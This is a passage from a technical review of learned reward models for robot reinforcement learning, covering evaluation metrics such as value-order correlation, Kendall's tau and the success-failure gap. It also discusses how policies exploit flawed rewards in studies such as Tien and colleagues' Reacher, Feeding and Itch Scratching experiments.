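The proposition assumes that the two endings get equal scores, so it doesn't show how often they do. A model can give the second cup a lower score, especially if its input includes the whole video so far. Zhang and colleagues scored 400 recordings of real robots on four tasks, with 234 successes and 166 failures. Many of the failed attempts reached what looked like a late stage of the task before the robot dropped the object or stalled, and the progress scores often stayed high afterward.

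For each model, they averaged the scores over each recording and calculated the probability that a random success would average higher than a random failure, which would be 0.5 by chance. It was 0.95 for their own model, 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for the Robo-Dopamine progress model. Robometer also outputs progress, so progress scores don't have to fail in this way. It may have done better because Liang and colleagues included failed attempts in its training. They gave these attempts no progress labels and trained the model to compare pairs of videos.

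The two high figures may overstate how well the models tell success from failure, though. All 166 failures came from a trained policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, so a model could score well partly by distinguishing human-guided motion from policy-driven motion.

### What image-text similarity leaves out

Rewards based on image-text similarity have an older version of the same problem. One network turns the images into a vector $u$, another turns the instruction into a vector $v$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

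$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The conversion into $u$ has to preserve everything that matters about the attempt, but it can easily lose the order of events. For instance, if $u$ is the average of the frame vectors, playing the video backward doesn't change it, so closing a drawer scores the same as opening it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested reward models by taking videos paired with matching instructions and altering the pairs so that they no longer matched. They reversed the frames in some cases and negated the instruction in others. They also joined two tasks together, then either swapped the order of the two videos or removed the second one while the instruction still asked for both. The models still gave these altered pairs high similarity scores.

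One of their alterations is less convincing, because when the video shows two tasks and the instruction mentions only the first, the robot has arguably done what it was told. High scores for the reversed, negated and incomplete pairs are clearer errors. These errors persisted even though Huang and colleagues had trained the models with similar altered pairs as negative examples. During reinforcement learning in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character also received rewards for falling off cliffs.

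All these tests used two-dimensional games, whose blocky graphics look very different from the photographs used to train the original networks. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, there were only about 300 examples for adapting the models to the new visuals. The scores might be more reliable on real camera images. The paper also suggests, as an untested illustration, that such a model could treat "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as similar because they share most of their words. More recent work with robots provides evidence on whether a reward model uses the name of the object.

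### Reading the task but not the object

Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts from their simulated drawer task with different instructions. The videos stayed the same, so any change in score had to come from the text. The table shows the average success probability Robometer gave to attempts that opened the middle drawer as requested and to failed attempts that opened the top drawer.

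| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last row shows that the model uses the instruction, because an unrelated task reduces every score to almost nothing. But it doesn't appear to use the name of the drawer. Asking for the top drawer raises the scores of the attempts that opened the middle one. If it used the name, the higher scores in the first two rows would be in opposite columns.

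The preference for the middle drawer may reflect how far the drawers moved. A success required moving the middle drawer 54 mm, while the top drawer was already partly open and moving it another 20 mm counted as opening the wrong one. A model that responds to visible opening would tend to score the middle-drawer attempts higher regardless of the instruction.

Scoring each video under both instructions and subtracting doesn't cancel this error. The average difference is $0.679 - 0.747 = -0.068$ for attempts that opened the middle drawer and $0.619 - 0.602 = 0.017$ for those that opened the top drawer, so the failures still score higher than the successes. The model's two scores don't contain the missing information, so no simple combination of them is likely to recover it.

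RoboReward's larger model made the same mistake. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave attempts that opened the middle drawer an average grade of 4.91 out of 5, and those that opened the top drawer 4.83. The rubric that Lee and colleagues used to check their training labels lists handling the wrong object as an example of a grade of 1. But that rule has little effect if the training videos rarely require the model to apply it. For example, in a video with only one drawer, a model can ignore a word like "top" or "middle" and still give the right grade.

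These errors matter more once a policy trains on the scores, because the policy can then open the wrong drawer more often even as the success rate rises.

### Different wording, different score

Some models have the opposite problem and change their scores when an instruction is reworded but the task stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots with known progress labels, along with 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions. Some paraphrases replaced individual words, some changed the sentence structure, and others switched between describing the action (as in "pull the drawer out") and the goal (as in "make sure the drawer is open").

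For many VLMs, this was enough to change the progress score substantially, and sometimes to turn a failure into a success. Scores varied more as the wording differed more from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly before answering were not reliably more stable. Models trained specifically to score robot videos were much more stable, although the drawer results show that they can still ignore a word that matters.

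Reward models need both Jeung and colleagues' paraphrase test and the drawer test, because a model whose scores didn't depend on the instruction at all would be perfectly stable under paraphrase. A useful model's score has to stay the same when "open" becomes "pull out" and change when "middle" becomes "top".

Reward errors that depend on wording usually don't average out over training, because a robot normally trains on one task with one fixed sentence. If that sentence happens to produce high scores for a certain kind of failure, it will do so in every rollout. Changing the wording between rollouts would average out some of this error, but any error that occurs with every paraphrase would remain.

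Irrelevant details other than wording can also affect a judgment. *GridWM-Judge* (2026) reports that VLMs judging attempts in simple grid worlds change their verdicts depending on the order of the evidence and how the scene is drawn. It suggests that this happens because the models don't reliably track how each action changes the world's state. The same problem could affect judgments of robot videos, but grid worlds are too simple to show how much.

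### How often reward models agree with people

Tian and colleagues tested reward models on ordinary robot attempts by comparing their outputs with human judgments from RoboArena, a project that evaluates robot policies at multiple sites. An evaluator chooses a task, several policies attempt it from similar starting positions, and the evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 without knowing which policy made it. The study used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each.

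It covered three models that learn in different ways. ReWiND was trained on demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. GVL prompts a general-purpose VLM, in this case GPT-5, to score the frames of a video from 0 to 100. GVL shuffles the frames so the VLM can't simply raise the score with time. Robo-Dopamine received three camera views and an image of the finished task.

For each task, Tian and colleagues took every pair of attempts with different human scores and checked whether reward models ranked the two in the same order as people did. They sorted the tasks into seven categories: pick and place, push or pull, open or close, stack, reorient, pour, and tool use. On pick and place, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. For reorienting objects and pouring, agreement was in the low to mid 60s. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%, where guessing would give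 50%.

The decline fits the explanations above. A misplaced object is usually visible in the final image, while the quality of a wipe or a pour depends more on what happened earlier. But there were only 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks. If each tool-use task had contributed one pair, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the differences among the three models in that category could easily be due to chance.

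The study's ranking method may also have lowered the agreement. It added up the frame scores over each attempt, so a robot that hovered short of the goal for a long time could again outscore one that finished quickly.

Adding up the progress scores from each frame can rank a failed attempt above a successful one, even when both are the same length. Suppose one robot reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 frames and stays there until frame 100, while another's score rises steadily to 1 as it finishes the task at frame 100. The unfinished attempt totals about 81 and the finished one about 51, although every frame score is accurate. Ranking by the final score would avoid this, as would using a model that outputs changes in progress, because those changes add up to the final score. Some of the disagreement with people may therefore come from adding up the scores rather than from the reward models themselves.

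The percentages also don't show whether the models score the worse attempt too high or the better one too low, since either error can put a pair in the wrong order. Tian and colleagues rely mainly on individual videos to support their claim that the models systematically reward bad behavior too much.

In one video, recorded on the researchers' own robot, the task was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. ReWiND and GVL were the two models that missed the spill in the pouring video described earlier. In both videos, the robot was still moving toward the visible goal. After the lid hit the bowl, it kept getting closer to the table, and a model that scores each frame separately can easily score that as progress.

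Elapsed-time labels can't be the whole explanation, because GVL also gives high scores to failed attempts. It uses GPT-5, which wasn't trained to predict $t/T$ for robot frames. GPT-5 was also instructed to give low scores to undesired behavior and allowed to give a score of 0 for clear safety violations.

Tian and colleagues argue that general training data rarely shows which robot behaviors people would penalize, or by how much, even if a model like GPT-5 has seen many accidents and failures in it. Their experiments give this some support, since adding written descriptions of common failures to the prompt did little, while adding videos of real failures helped.

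### What the cameras don't show

The images may also not contain enough information to distinguish success from failure. A camera can show two fingers on either side of a handle, but not how hard they are gripping it. Force, touch and sound data might reveal a weak grip before the handle slips. The robot's arm can also hide the point of contact, and a short slip can fall between two frames. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, Robometer received only eight frames from each attempt.

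Tian and colleagues accept that limited sensing is a problem but doubt that it explains the high scores they found, because people could judge the same behavior without force or touch measurements. This is a reasonable point about collisions and spills that are visible on video, but it is less convincing for contact. If the evaluators also watched the robot directly, they may have seen details that the cameras missed.

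Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics and for estimating progress, to grade real attempts from 1 to 5. They then separately asked it to describe the videos in detail. They report three errors by the model that show how hard it can be to tell whether a mistake came from a poor view or from poor judgment.

In the first example, the robot was supposed to pull out a drawer. The gripper missed the handle and fell to the right of it, and the drawer stayed shut. The model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It accurately described the furniture and even the label on a can of green beans, but it wrongly described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box backward.

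In the second case, the robot had to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The video ended with the monkey in the air above the towel, but the model again gave 5 out of 5 and described the gripper lowering the toy onto the towel. Lee and colleagues call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame "ambiguous" in another. A second camera at table height would probably have shown whether the toy was touching the towel. But an unclear frame doesn't justify a perfect score, and the model based its score on how such a task usually ends.

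The third error was a false negative. The robot pulled the drawer open, but the model gave the attempt only 2 out of 5. The description covered the gripper's approach and ended with it apparently ready to grasp the handle, so it left out the drawer opening.

The descriptions came from a separate request, so they don't prove why the model chose its grades. But they match the grades closely. The description of each attempt graded too high includes an event that didn't happen, and the description of the attempt graded too low omits one that did. A general tendency to be generous would explain the two high grades but not the low one. Lowering every grade would give the robot even less credit for opening the drawer.

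## Does a smoothly rising reward curve show that a reward is useful?

Papers on reward models often plot the model's scores over the course of an attempt. For a successful attempt, the curve should rise from near 0 to about 1 as the robot finishes. Such a curve is weak evidence that the model can judge the task, because anything that increases during a video, such as elapsed time, also produces a rising curve.

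### Reward curves as evidence

A plot is more informative when it includes failures. Liang and colleagues plotted Robometer's scores for three attempts to put a marker in a pen holder. In one, the robot approached the holder but dropped the marker. Robometer's score climbed during the approach and fell sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high.

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared one success with one failure on each of two simulated tasks. In the failed attempt to open a window, the robot made the opening motion without touching the handle. This misled two of the older reward models, but the score from the paper's own model, also called TimeRewarder, rose only when the robot made progress on the task.

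Two pairs of curves are weak evidence that a reward is useful. Suppose a model scores a random success above a random failure 65% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. It would still rank both pairs correctly 42% of the time, even if the experimenters picked the examples at random.

The plotted curve can also look smoother than the reward the robot trains on. Zhang and colleagues averaged each Dream2Reward score with earlier ones before plotting, but trained their policies on the raw scores. They say so in the paper, but a reader who looked only at the plot would underestimate how noisy the reward is.

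### Value-order correlation

Value-order correlation (VOC) turns the impression of a rising curve into a number. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), the paper behind GVL, introduced it as the correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames in an expert video:

$$\text{VOC} = \operatorname{corr}\big((v_1, \dots, v_T),\ (1, \dots, T)\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the score for frame $t$. A VOC of 1 means that the scores rise throughout, 0 means that they have no overall trend, and −1 means that they fall throughout.

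According to *OpenGVL* (2025), the original method uses a rank correlation, either Spearman's or Kendall's. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank. If no scores are tied, it equals

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{T(T^2-1)},$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between a frame's position in the video and the rank of its score. Take five frames with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The second and third are out of order by one rank each, so the sum of squares is 2 and the VOC is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

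Robometer uses Pearson's correlation instead, which reaches 1 only if the scores rise in a straight line, as the elapsed-time labels $t/T$ do. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1 have a Spearman VOC of 1 but a Pearson VOC of about 0.73. Yet for a drawer that stays shut until the last moment, these scores could be more accurate than evenly rising ones. VOC values from papers that use different versions are not directly comparable.

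Both versions assume that progress increases with time, which is reasonable for an expert demonstration but not for a failure. Suppose a robot pulls a drawer most of the way open and the drawer then slides shut, so that the true progress is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. A model that outputs exactly these values has a Spearman VOC of 0. On this video, a VOC near 1 would show that the model had missed the failure.

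For this reason, *ProcVLM* (2026) computes VOC only on successful attempts and uses a separate measure for failed ones. This measure is the time between the first peak in predicted progress and the moment a person marked the attempt as going wrong, as a fraction of the video's length. It is most informative when the failure starts early. If the failure starts in the last 5% of the video, a score that rises until the end has an error of at most 0.05.

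Researchers can also use VOC to judge videos if they already trust the model. The GVL paper argues that poor attempts should then have a low VOC. Liang and colleagues used Robometer with this idea as one way to find relevant segments in unlabeled recordings. But if a model's predictions mostly follow elapsed time, this filter lets failures through along with successes.

### A clock as a reward model

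The extreme case is a program that ignores the image and gives frame $t$ a score of $t/T$, where $T$ is the length of the video. Its VOC is exactly 1 on every video, whether the robot opens the right drawer, opens the wrong one or stands still. A score of $t/200$ has the same correlation with time, so the program doesn't need the video's length.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues tested reward models on their benchmark of 1,117 real-robot videos and included this clock as a control. The clock's VOC of 1.000 was higher than any actual model's. But the clock would be useless for training. If the reward is the change in its score, the robot receives the same amount at every step whatever it does.

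GVL shuffles the frames, so a program that merely counts them would have a VOC of about 0. But a model can still infer the time from the position of the arm, and many later models receive the frames in order.

Real reward models partly track elapsed time. The survey looked at attempts that ended incomplete or included setbacks, where elapsed time and the state of the task diverged. On most of these attempts, nearly two-thirds of the models gave scores that correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the state of the task.

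In one video, a robot was supposed to put books back on a shelf but knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, which reduced true progress to zero. The survey shows curves for nine models, and the scores of five fell in response. PRIMO-R1, a model that reasons in text about the video, ended with a higher score than before the shelf fell. Its VOC on the benchmark's successful attempts was nonetheless 0.83, one of the highest among models built to judge robots.

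### Playing the video backward

Reversing the video can reveal whether a reward only tracks elapsed time. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) plays a successful attempt forward and then backward as one continuous sequence. Its Cycle-VOC score averages the reward's correlation with rising progress in the first half and its correlation with falling progress in the second. A reward that only tracks elapsed time keeps rising, so it gets 1 for the first half, −1 for the second and 0 overall.

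| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| TOPReward, 32B version | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RoboReward, 8B version | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 |

TOPReward's reward is the probability that a VLM gives to the answer "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. If TOPReward scored the same 0.94 on the forward half as in the ordinary test, it must have averaged about −0.43 on the backward half. The reward therefore tended to keep rising while the robot appeared to undo its work. Liu and colleagues had removed the written timestamps from the model's input, so those could not have caused the rise.

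RoboReward's Cycle-VOC is about half its VOC. A model would get this result if its score rose correctly and then showed no trend during the reversal, for example because the score stayed at the top grade.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proposed a similar check, which scores the reversed video separately and combines the result with the ordinary VOC.

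Reversed videos are an easier test than real failures. Robometer passes the reversal test, but its training included rewound videos. In the survey's benchmark of real attempts, it predicted a fall in progress at only 26% of the moments when progress fell.

### Ranking agreement and the success-failure gap

VOC compares frames within one video. To find out whether a model prefers good attempts to bad ones, its scores have to be compared across videos. Kendall's tau does this for several attempts at the same task, usually with the final score of each. For every pair of attempts, it checks whether the model's order matches the true order:

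$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose a failed, a partial and a successful attempt get final scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so tau is 1/3. The clock gives every attempt a final score of 1, so all its pairs are tied and its tau is 0.

The success-failure gap is the average final score of the successes minus that of the failures. Unlike tau, it measures the size of the difference. If all successes end at 0.52 and all failures at 0.50, tau is 1 but the gap is only 0.02, which noise in the scores could easily hide during training.

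The gap depends on the scale of the scores, which makes it harder to compare across models. Zhang and colleagues first rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, and their version of the gap uses the scores from every step of an attempt, not just the final one. On their real-robot recordings, the gap was 0.38 for Dream2Reward and 0.25 for Robometer, although the two models ranked successes above failures almost equally well. With this kind of rescaling, a few extreme scores can shrink a model's gap without changing how well it ranks the other attempts.

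A tau or a gap based on final scores does not depend on earlier scores. A model that outputs 0 until the last frame and then outputs the correct final score has a perfect tau and the largest possible gap, but it offers no more guidance than a plain success signal.

VOC and tau often rank real models differently. In the survey's benchmark, PRIMO-R1 had a VOC of 0.83, while RynnValue-4B, which predicts the seconds left until completion, had a VOC of 0.46. But RynnValue-4B ranked attempts better, with a tau of 0.42 compared with 0.29 for PRIMO-R1.

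### How Robometer's training changed each measure

Comparisons between different models leave many possible explanations for such a disagreement. Liang and colleagues narrowed these down by training three versions of Robometer that differed only in their training signals. The first learned only to predict progress. The second also learned to choose the better of two videos, and the third learned both tasks with failed rollouts added to the video comparisons.

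They tested these versions on recordings from scenes absent from the training data. The full set contains 976 recordings from three institutions. They also ran a smaller experiment in the LIBERO simulator. There, they trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations, added 1,929 failures for the third version, and tested on other tasks.

| Training | Unseen real scenes: VOC | Tau | Gap | LIBERO: VOC | Tau | Gap |
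|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Plus preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Plus failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On the unseen real scenes, VOC barely changed from the first version to the third, while tau doubled from 0.31 to 0.64 and the gap quadrupled. If no scores are tied, that rise in tau means the model went from putting about 66% of the pairs in the right order to 82%. Anyone who looked only at VOC would have concluded that the extra training signals made almost no difference.

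In LIBERO, VOC would have led to the wrong choice. Adding preferences lowered VOC from 0.96 to 0.90, even though the model became better at ranking attempts and its gap doubled.

A second experiment used RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 simulated and real recordings of robot failures and corrections. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on this data and compared it with the released Robometer, which is built on the same general-purpose VLM but had no additional training on RoboFAC.

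The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had a higher VOC than Robometer (0.701 compared with 0.652), but a much lower tau (0.067 compared with 0.436) and a much smaller gap (0.005 compared with 0.141). It had learned to give rising scores to successful attempts, but on average its final scores for successes and failures were almost identical. Fine-tuning all the network's parameters instead raised its VOC to 0.727 but its tau only to 0.102.

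The three measures can also improve together, as they did when Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer itself on RoboFAC in the same two ways. The better version reached a VOC of 0.884, a tau of 0.802 and a gap of 0.302. But training can also produce a score that rises on successes without producing good ranking.

### Measuring the stream of scores

A robot may receive a reward at every step, so how the scores vary during an attempt also matters. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation for Dream2Reward, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, using rollouts from 40 tasks. People had graded each rollout from 1 to 5. For each model and task, they subtracted the median score and divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median.

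The first measure is the share of flat steps, where the score changes by no more than 0.02 MAD from the previous step. The second, signal coverage, is the share of steps where the score is more than 0.5 MAD from the rollout's own median. The third is how often the score is below the task's median, which counts as negative reward, in rollouts graded 1 or 2 only. The fourth is the mutual information between reward and time, which is 0 if knowing the time doesn't help predict the reward.

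The last two rows of the table are calculations for a clock and for random numbers between 0 and 1, assuming rollouts of fewer than 200 steps.

| Source of the scores | Flat steps | Signal coverage | Negative reward on poor rollouts | Mutual information with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream2Reward | 2.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% | 0.011 |
| Robometer | 3.2% | 92.5% | 41.3% | 0.083 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 57.7% | 42.2% | 6.1% | 0.042 |
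| Clock | 0% | 75% | 50% | 2.30 |
| Random numbers | about 1% | 75% | 50% | about 0 |

A high share of flat steps can reveal that a model rarely responds to anything, as seems to be true of Robo-Dopamine here. But a low share doesn't show that the changes are correct, and random numbers do better on this measure than any of the three models. The measure also penalizes a model for flat scores that are correct, such as when the robot is standing still.

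Signal coverage has much the same weakness. It measures how spread out the scores are, but not whether the high ones are given to the good moments. Both the clock and the random numbers have far better coverage than Robo-Dopamine.

Of these measures, only negative reward on poor rollouts uses human grades. It is also the only one on which Dream2Reward's advantage over random numbers is hard to explain without some sensitivity to quality. But it counts a step as negative only if its score is below the task's median, which splits the scores in half. If all of a task's rollouts are poor, even a perfect model can't put many more than half of their steps below the median. Excluding scores exactly at the median also penalizes a model whose score rarely moves. The measure ignores timing too, so a model could do well on it even if it gives low scores during a sound approach and high ones as the robot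 drops the object.

Measuring the mutual information between a reward and time immediately identifies a reward that only tracks elapsed time. But random numbers get a nearly perfect result on this test because they share almost no information with time. A good progress score can't get such a result on successful attempts, because progress really does increase with time there.

### What VOC is good for

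A low VOC on successful attempts is a useful warning. If a model's scores don't trend upward while a robot opens a drawer without mistakes, the model is probably not tracking progress on the task. LIV, an older model based on image-text similarity, had a VOC of only 0.08 in *RoboValue*. When Liang and colleagues replaced Robometer's pretrained VLM with a version of ReWiND's smaller network, VOC on the unseen scenes dropped from 0.94 to 0.51. Tau fell to 0.01 and the gap to 0.02, so in this case the drop in VOC reflected a real problem.

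VOC is much less useful for choosing among models that already follow successful attempts. *ProgressFlip* (2026) trained several kinds of progress model on its own tasks and tested them on recordings that included failures and human interventions. In simulation, four of the older methods had VOCs between just under 0.97 and 1. On one of the paper's tests of local failure detection, where guessing would score 50%, they scored between 46% and 56%. ProgressFlip's own model scored 65%, though its VOC was no higher than the best of the others.

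TimeRewarder, one of those four methods, had a VOC of 0.97 and scored 52% on failure detection. In its own paper, however, it had a high VOC and also produced good policies. Liu and colleagues trained it on 100 expert videos for each of ten simulated tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of manipulation problems. It learned to predict how far apart two frames are in time, giving a negative number if they are in reverse order. On new expert videos, it had the highest VOC of the three models they compared.

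During policy training, the reward at each step was the predicted time difference between the current frame and the next, plus a success bonus from the simulator. TimeRewarder produced the best policies on nine of the ten tasks and outperformed Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine. The other learned rewards had the same success bonus, so the bonus alone doesn't explain TimeRewarder's lead over them.

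A high VOC doesn't explain it either. A score that only counted time steps would have had a perfect VOC in this experiment, but its reward would have been the same at every step, so only the success bonus would have guided the robot. TimeRewarder's scores must have responded to what the robot was doing. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed frame pairs from its training, the policies became much worse on two tasks where failed grasps are common, because the model then treated those grasps as partial successes.

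## What does a comparison of total rewards prove?

A learned return means little until there is another number to compare it with. Five comparisons are common, and they support very different conclusions.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One policy's learned return, early and late in training | The algorithm is finding behavior that the model scores higher | Whether that behavior does the task |
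| Successful and failed rollouts under one model | The model distinguishes these recordings | How it scores behavior that training will produce later |
| A trained policy and a known better one under one model | Whether the reward ranks the two correctly | Whether the reward has other faults |
| Learned return and true outcome across saved versions of a policy | Whether the two still rise together | Why they separate, if they do |
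| Totals from two reward models | Nothing on its own | Which model is better |

### Learned return during training

The learned return typically rises during training as the policy changes. This shows that the algorithm is finding behavior with higher scores, but a reward model that gives high scores for opening the wrong drawer can produce the same curve as a correct one.

A flat reward curve is just as ambiguous. The reward may provide no signal, the robot may never earn any reward, or the policy may have been near the maximum from the start.

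Even a rising curve supports the modest conclusion only if the total is calculated the same way throughout training. Some methods keep updating the reward model while the policy learns, so early and late scores come from different models. Others divide the rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which can flatten the curve even when the behavior changes a lot. Rescoring saved rollouts from the whole run with one frozen model avoids both problems.

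Episode length can also change the total reward. With a penalty per step, the total rises when the robot finishes sooner, but also when a faulty success detector ends attempts early. Liang and colleagues had such a detector when they trained a real arm with RoboReward. The model often gave its top grade to behavior from an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object, and the top grade ended the attempt. Logging episode length and an independently measured success rate alongside the total reward makes such a false improvement easy to spot.

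### Successful and failed attempts

If a reward model gives higher total rewards to recorded successes than to recorded failures, it can distinguish the two on those recordings. This is a stronger result than a rising reward curve, but the recordings include only the failures that someone happened to collect.

The outcome can also depend on how the experimenter combines the scores. Sums and averages can favor a stalled attempt over a successful one. Comparing final scores avoids this problem, but not if the experimenter first rescales each attempt's scores from 0 to 1, because an attempt that stalls at 0.8 then ends at 1, just like a success. Liang and colleagues didn't rescale scores this way when they ranked attempts with TOPReward, because most attempts would have ended near 1.

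On Zhang and colleagues' 400 real-robot recordings, Robo-Dopamine's scores were on average 0.107 higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many failed attempts reached a late stage and then stalled, and each stalled step with a high score raises the average. The higher average therefore doesn't show that failed attempts also ended with higher scores than successful ones.

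A comparison of totals is most useful when it combines the scores exactly as training will. If a policy will receive the progress score itself at every step, the average is still the relevant summary, and the policy could earn more per step by failing the way those rollouts did. If the policy will instead receive the change in progress, the experimenter should add up the changes, and the same scores may then favor the successes.

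### The optimization verification test

When a trained policy performs badly, the reward may favor bad behavior, or the learning algorithm (the optimizer) may have failed to find the behavior the reward favors. A simple test can often distinguish these cases. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) calls it the optimization verification test and illustrates it with a helicopter that must land with its engine off.

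In Ng's example, the learned controller lands less smoothly and less safely than a human pilot. The engineer computes the total reward for both landings. If the pilot's landing has the higher reward, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the optimizer failed to find a higher-reward behavior. Otherwise, the reward function is wrong about this pair, and a better optimizer would not fix the problem.

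For robot policies, let $J$ be the expected true return and $\hat J$ the expected learned return. The test starts with a reference policy that is known to be better, so that $J(\pi_{\text{good}}) > J(\pi_{\text{trained}})$, and then compares their learned returns:

$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{trained}}) \ge \hat J(\pi_{\text{good}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reward is at fault},$$

$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{trained}}) < \hat J(\pi_{\text{good}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the optimizer fell short}.$$

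The reference only has to be better than the trained policy, not optimal, so a person guiding the robot through the task is often good enough. Ng applies the same test to machine translation, where a program searches for the sentence with the highest learned score.

If the worse of two policies has the higher learned return, the reward ranks them in the wrong order. If the reward ranks them correctly, it may still rank other pairs wrongly.

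Suppose a robot is told to open the middle drawer. Doing so has a learned return of 30, stalling in front of the drawer has 20, and opening the top drawer has 40. If training produces a policy that stalls, the test correctly shows that the optimizer failed to maximize the learned return. But a stronger optimizer would find a policy that opens the top drawer, so the engineer has to repeat the test whenever training produces a new policy.

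### What has to match

The comparison should use the same objective as training, including the discount factor. In the earlier example of plain progress differences, a slow success had the higher undiscounted total, but a fast dead end had the higher discounted return. Someone comparing undiscounted totals would wrongly blame the optimizer for choosing the dead end, which scores higher on the objective used in training.

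Some algorithms also maximize more than the reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common choice for robots, adds a bonus for varied actions. Doubling every reward is otherwise harmless, but here it can change the balance between the return and this bonus. An optimizer that seems to have fallen short may have produced a policy with less reward but more varied actions.

Both policies also need the same starting positions, time limit and rules for ending an attempt. If a person's demonstration stops when the drawer opens but the policy's recording continues for another 150 steps, the difference in total reward partly reflects the difference in length. The comparison also needs many attempts from each policy, because training maximizes the average total over many attempts.

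Reward models may also score a human demonstration too high, because many were trained on human-guided recordings and may favor that kind of motion. This would inflate the reference's total and make a failure look like the optimizer's fault when the reward is partly responsible. A policy trained on the true reward is a better reference if one is available.

Finally, the same algorithm can succeed in one training run and fail in another, depending on its random seed, the number that determines its random choices. Averaging the learned returns of several runs before applying the test can mix a run where the optimizer failed with one where it exploited the reward. It is safer to test each run separately and report how many gave each result.

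### Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching

Jeremy Tien and colleagues used this kind of comparison in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their 2022 experiments predate current video-based reward models. Their reward models were small networks that took numbers from a simulator, such as joint angles and distances, as input, which made it easier to find what had gone wrong.

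In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 rollouts, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. In each of the 52,326 pairs of rollouts, they labeled the one with the higher true return as better, and they trained the reward model on these labels.

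They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The second policy served as the good reference. The table gives averages over three seeds, and the first number in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Preference accuracy on test pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 vs. 3.4 | −42.7 vs. −5.6 | 10% vs. 83% |
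| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 vs. 124.0 | −27.4 vs. 128.9 | 60% vs. 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 vs. 10.3 | −47.2 vs. 248.4 | 1% vs. 97% |

In all three tasks, the worse policy had the higher learned return, so the problem was the learned reward. The reference policies' high success rates also show that reinforcement learning could solve these tasks with the right reward.

The errors were large. Under the preference formula given earlier, the difference of 41.6 in Reacher means odds of more than a billion billion to one in favor of the arm that usually missed the target. Even the smallest difference, 6.3 in Itch Scratching, means odds of about 550 to one.

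### The features behind the failures

In Reacher, the policy learned to fold the arm up and spin it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave a far higher score to a folded arm that was also spinning. High joint speed was slightly correlated with high true reward in the training data, and the model had given speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the policy spun the arm so much faster than in any recording that the speed term produced a large return.

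The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the actions, not on joint speeds or angles. When Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and angles from the reward model's inputs, the policy improved drastically. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation alone.

The Feeding robot moved the spoon toward the mouth and then past it, behind the person's head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed difference between their positions usually meant the spoon was closer. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference when it should have favored a smaller distance. Once the spoon passed the mouth, the difference became negative and the reward kept rising.

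Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help here because the model had learned the wrong relationship from an input that is essential to the task, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

In Itch Scratching, the model made a similar mistake about signed distance and gave too much weight to the movements of two arm joints. The robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. This earned more learned reward than scratching did, although the model had correctly ranked another kind of flailing below scratching.

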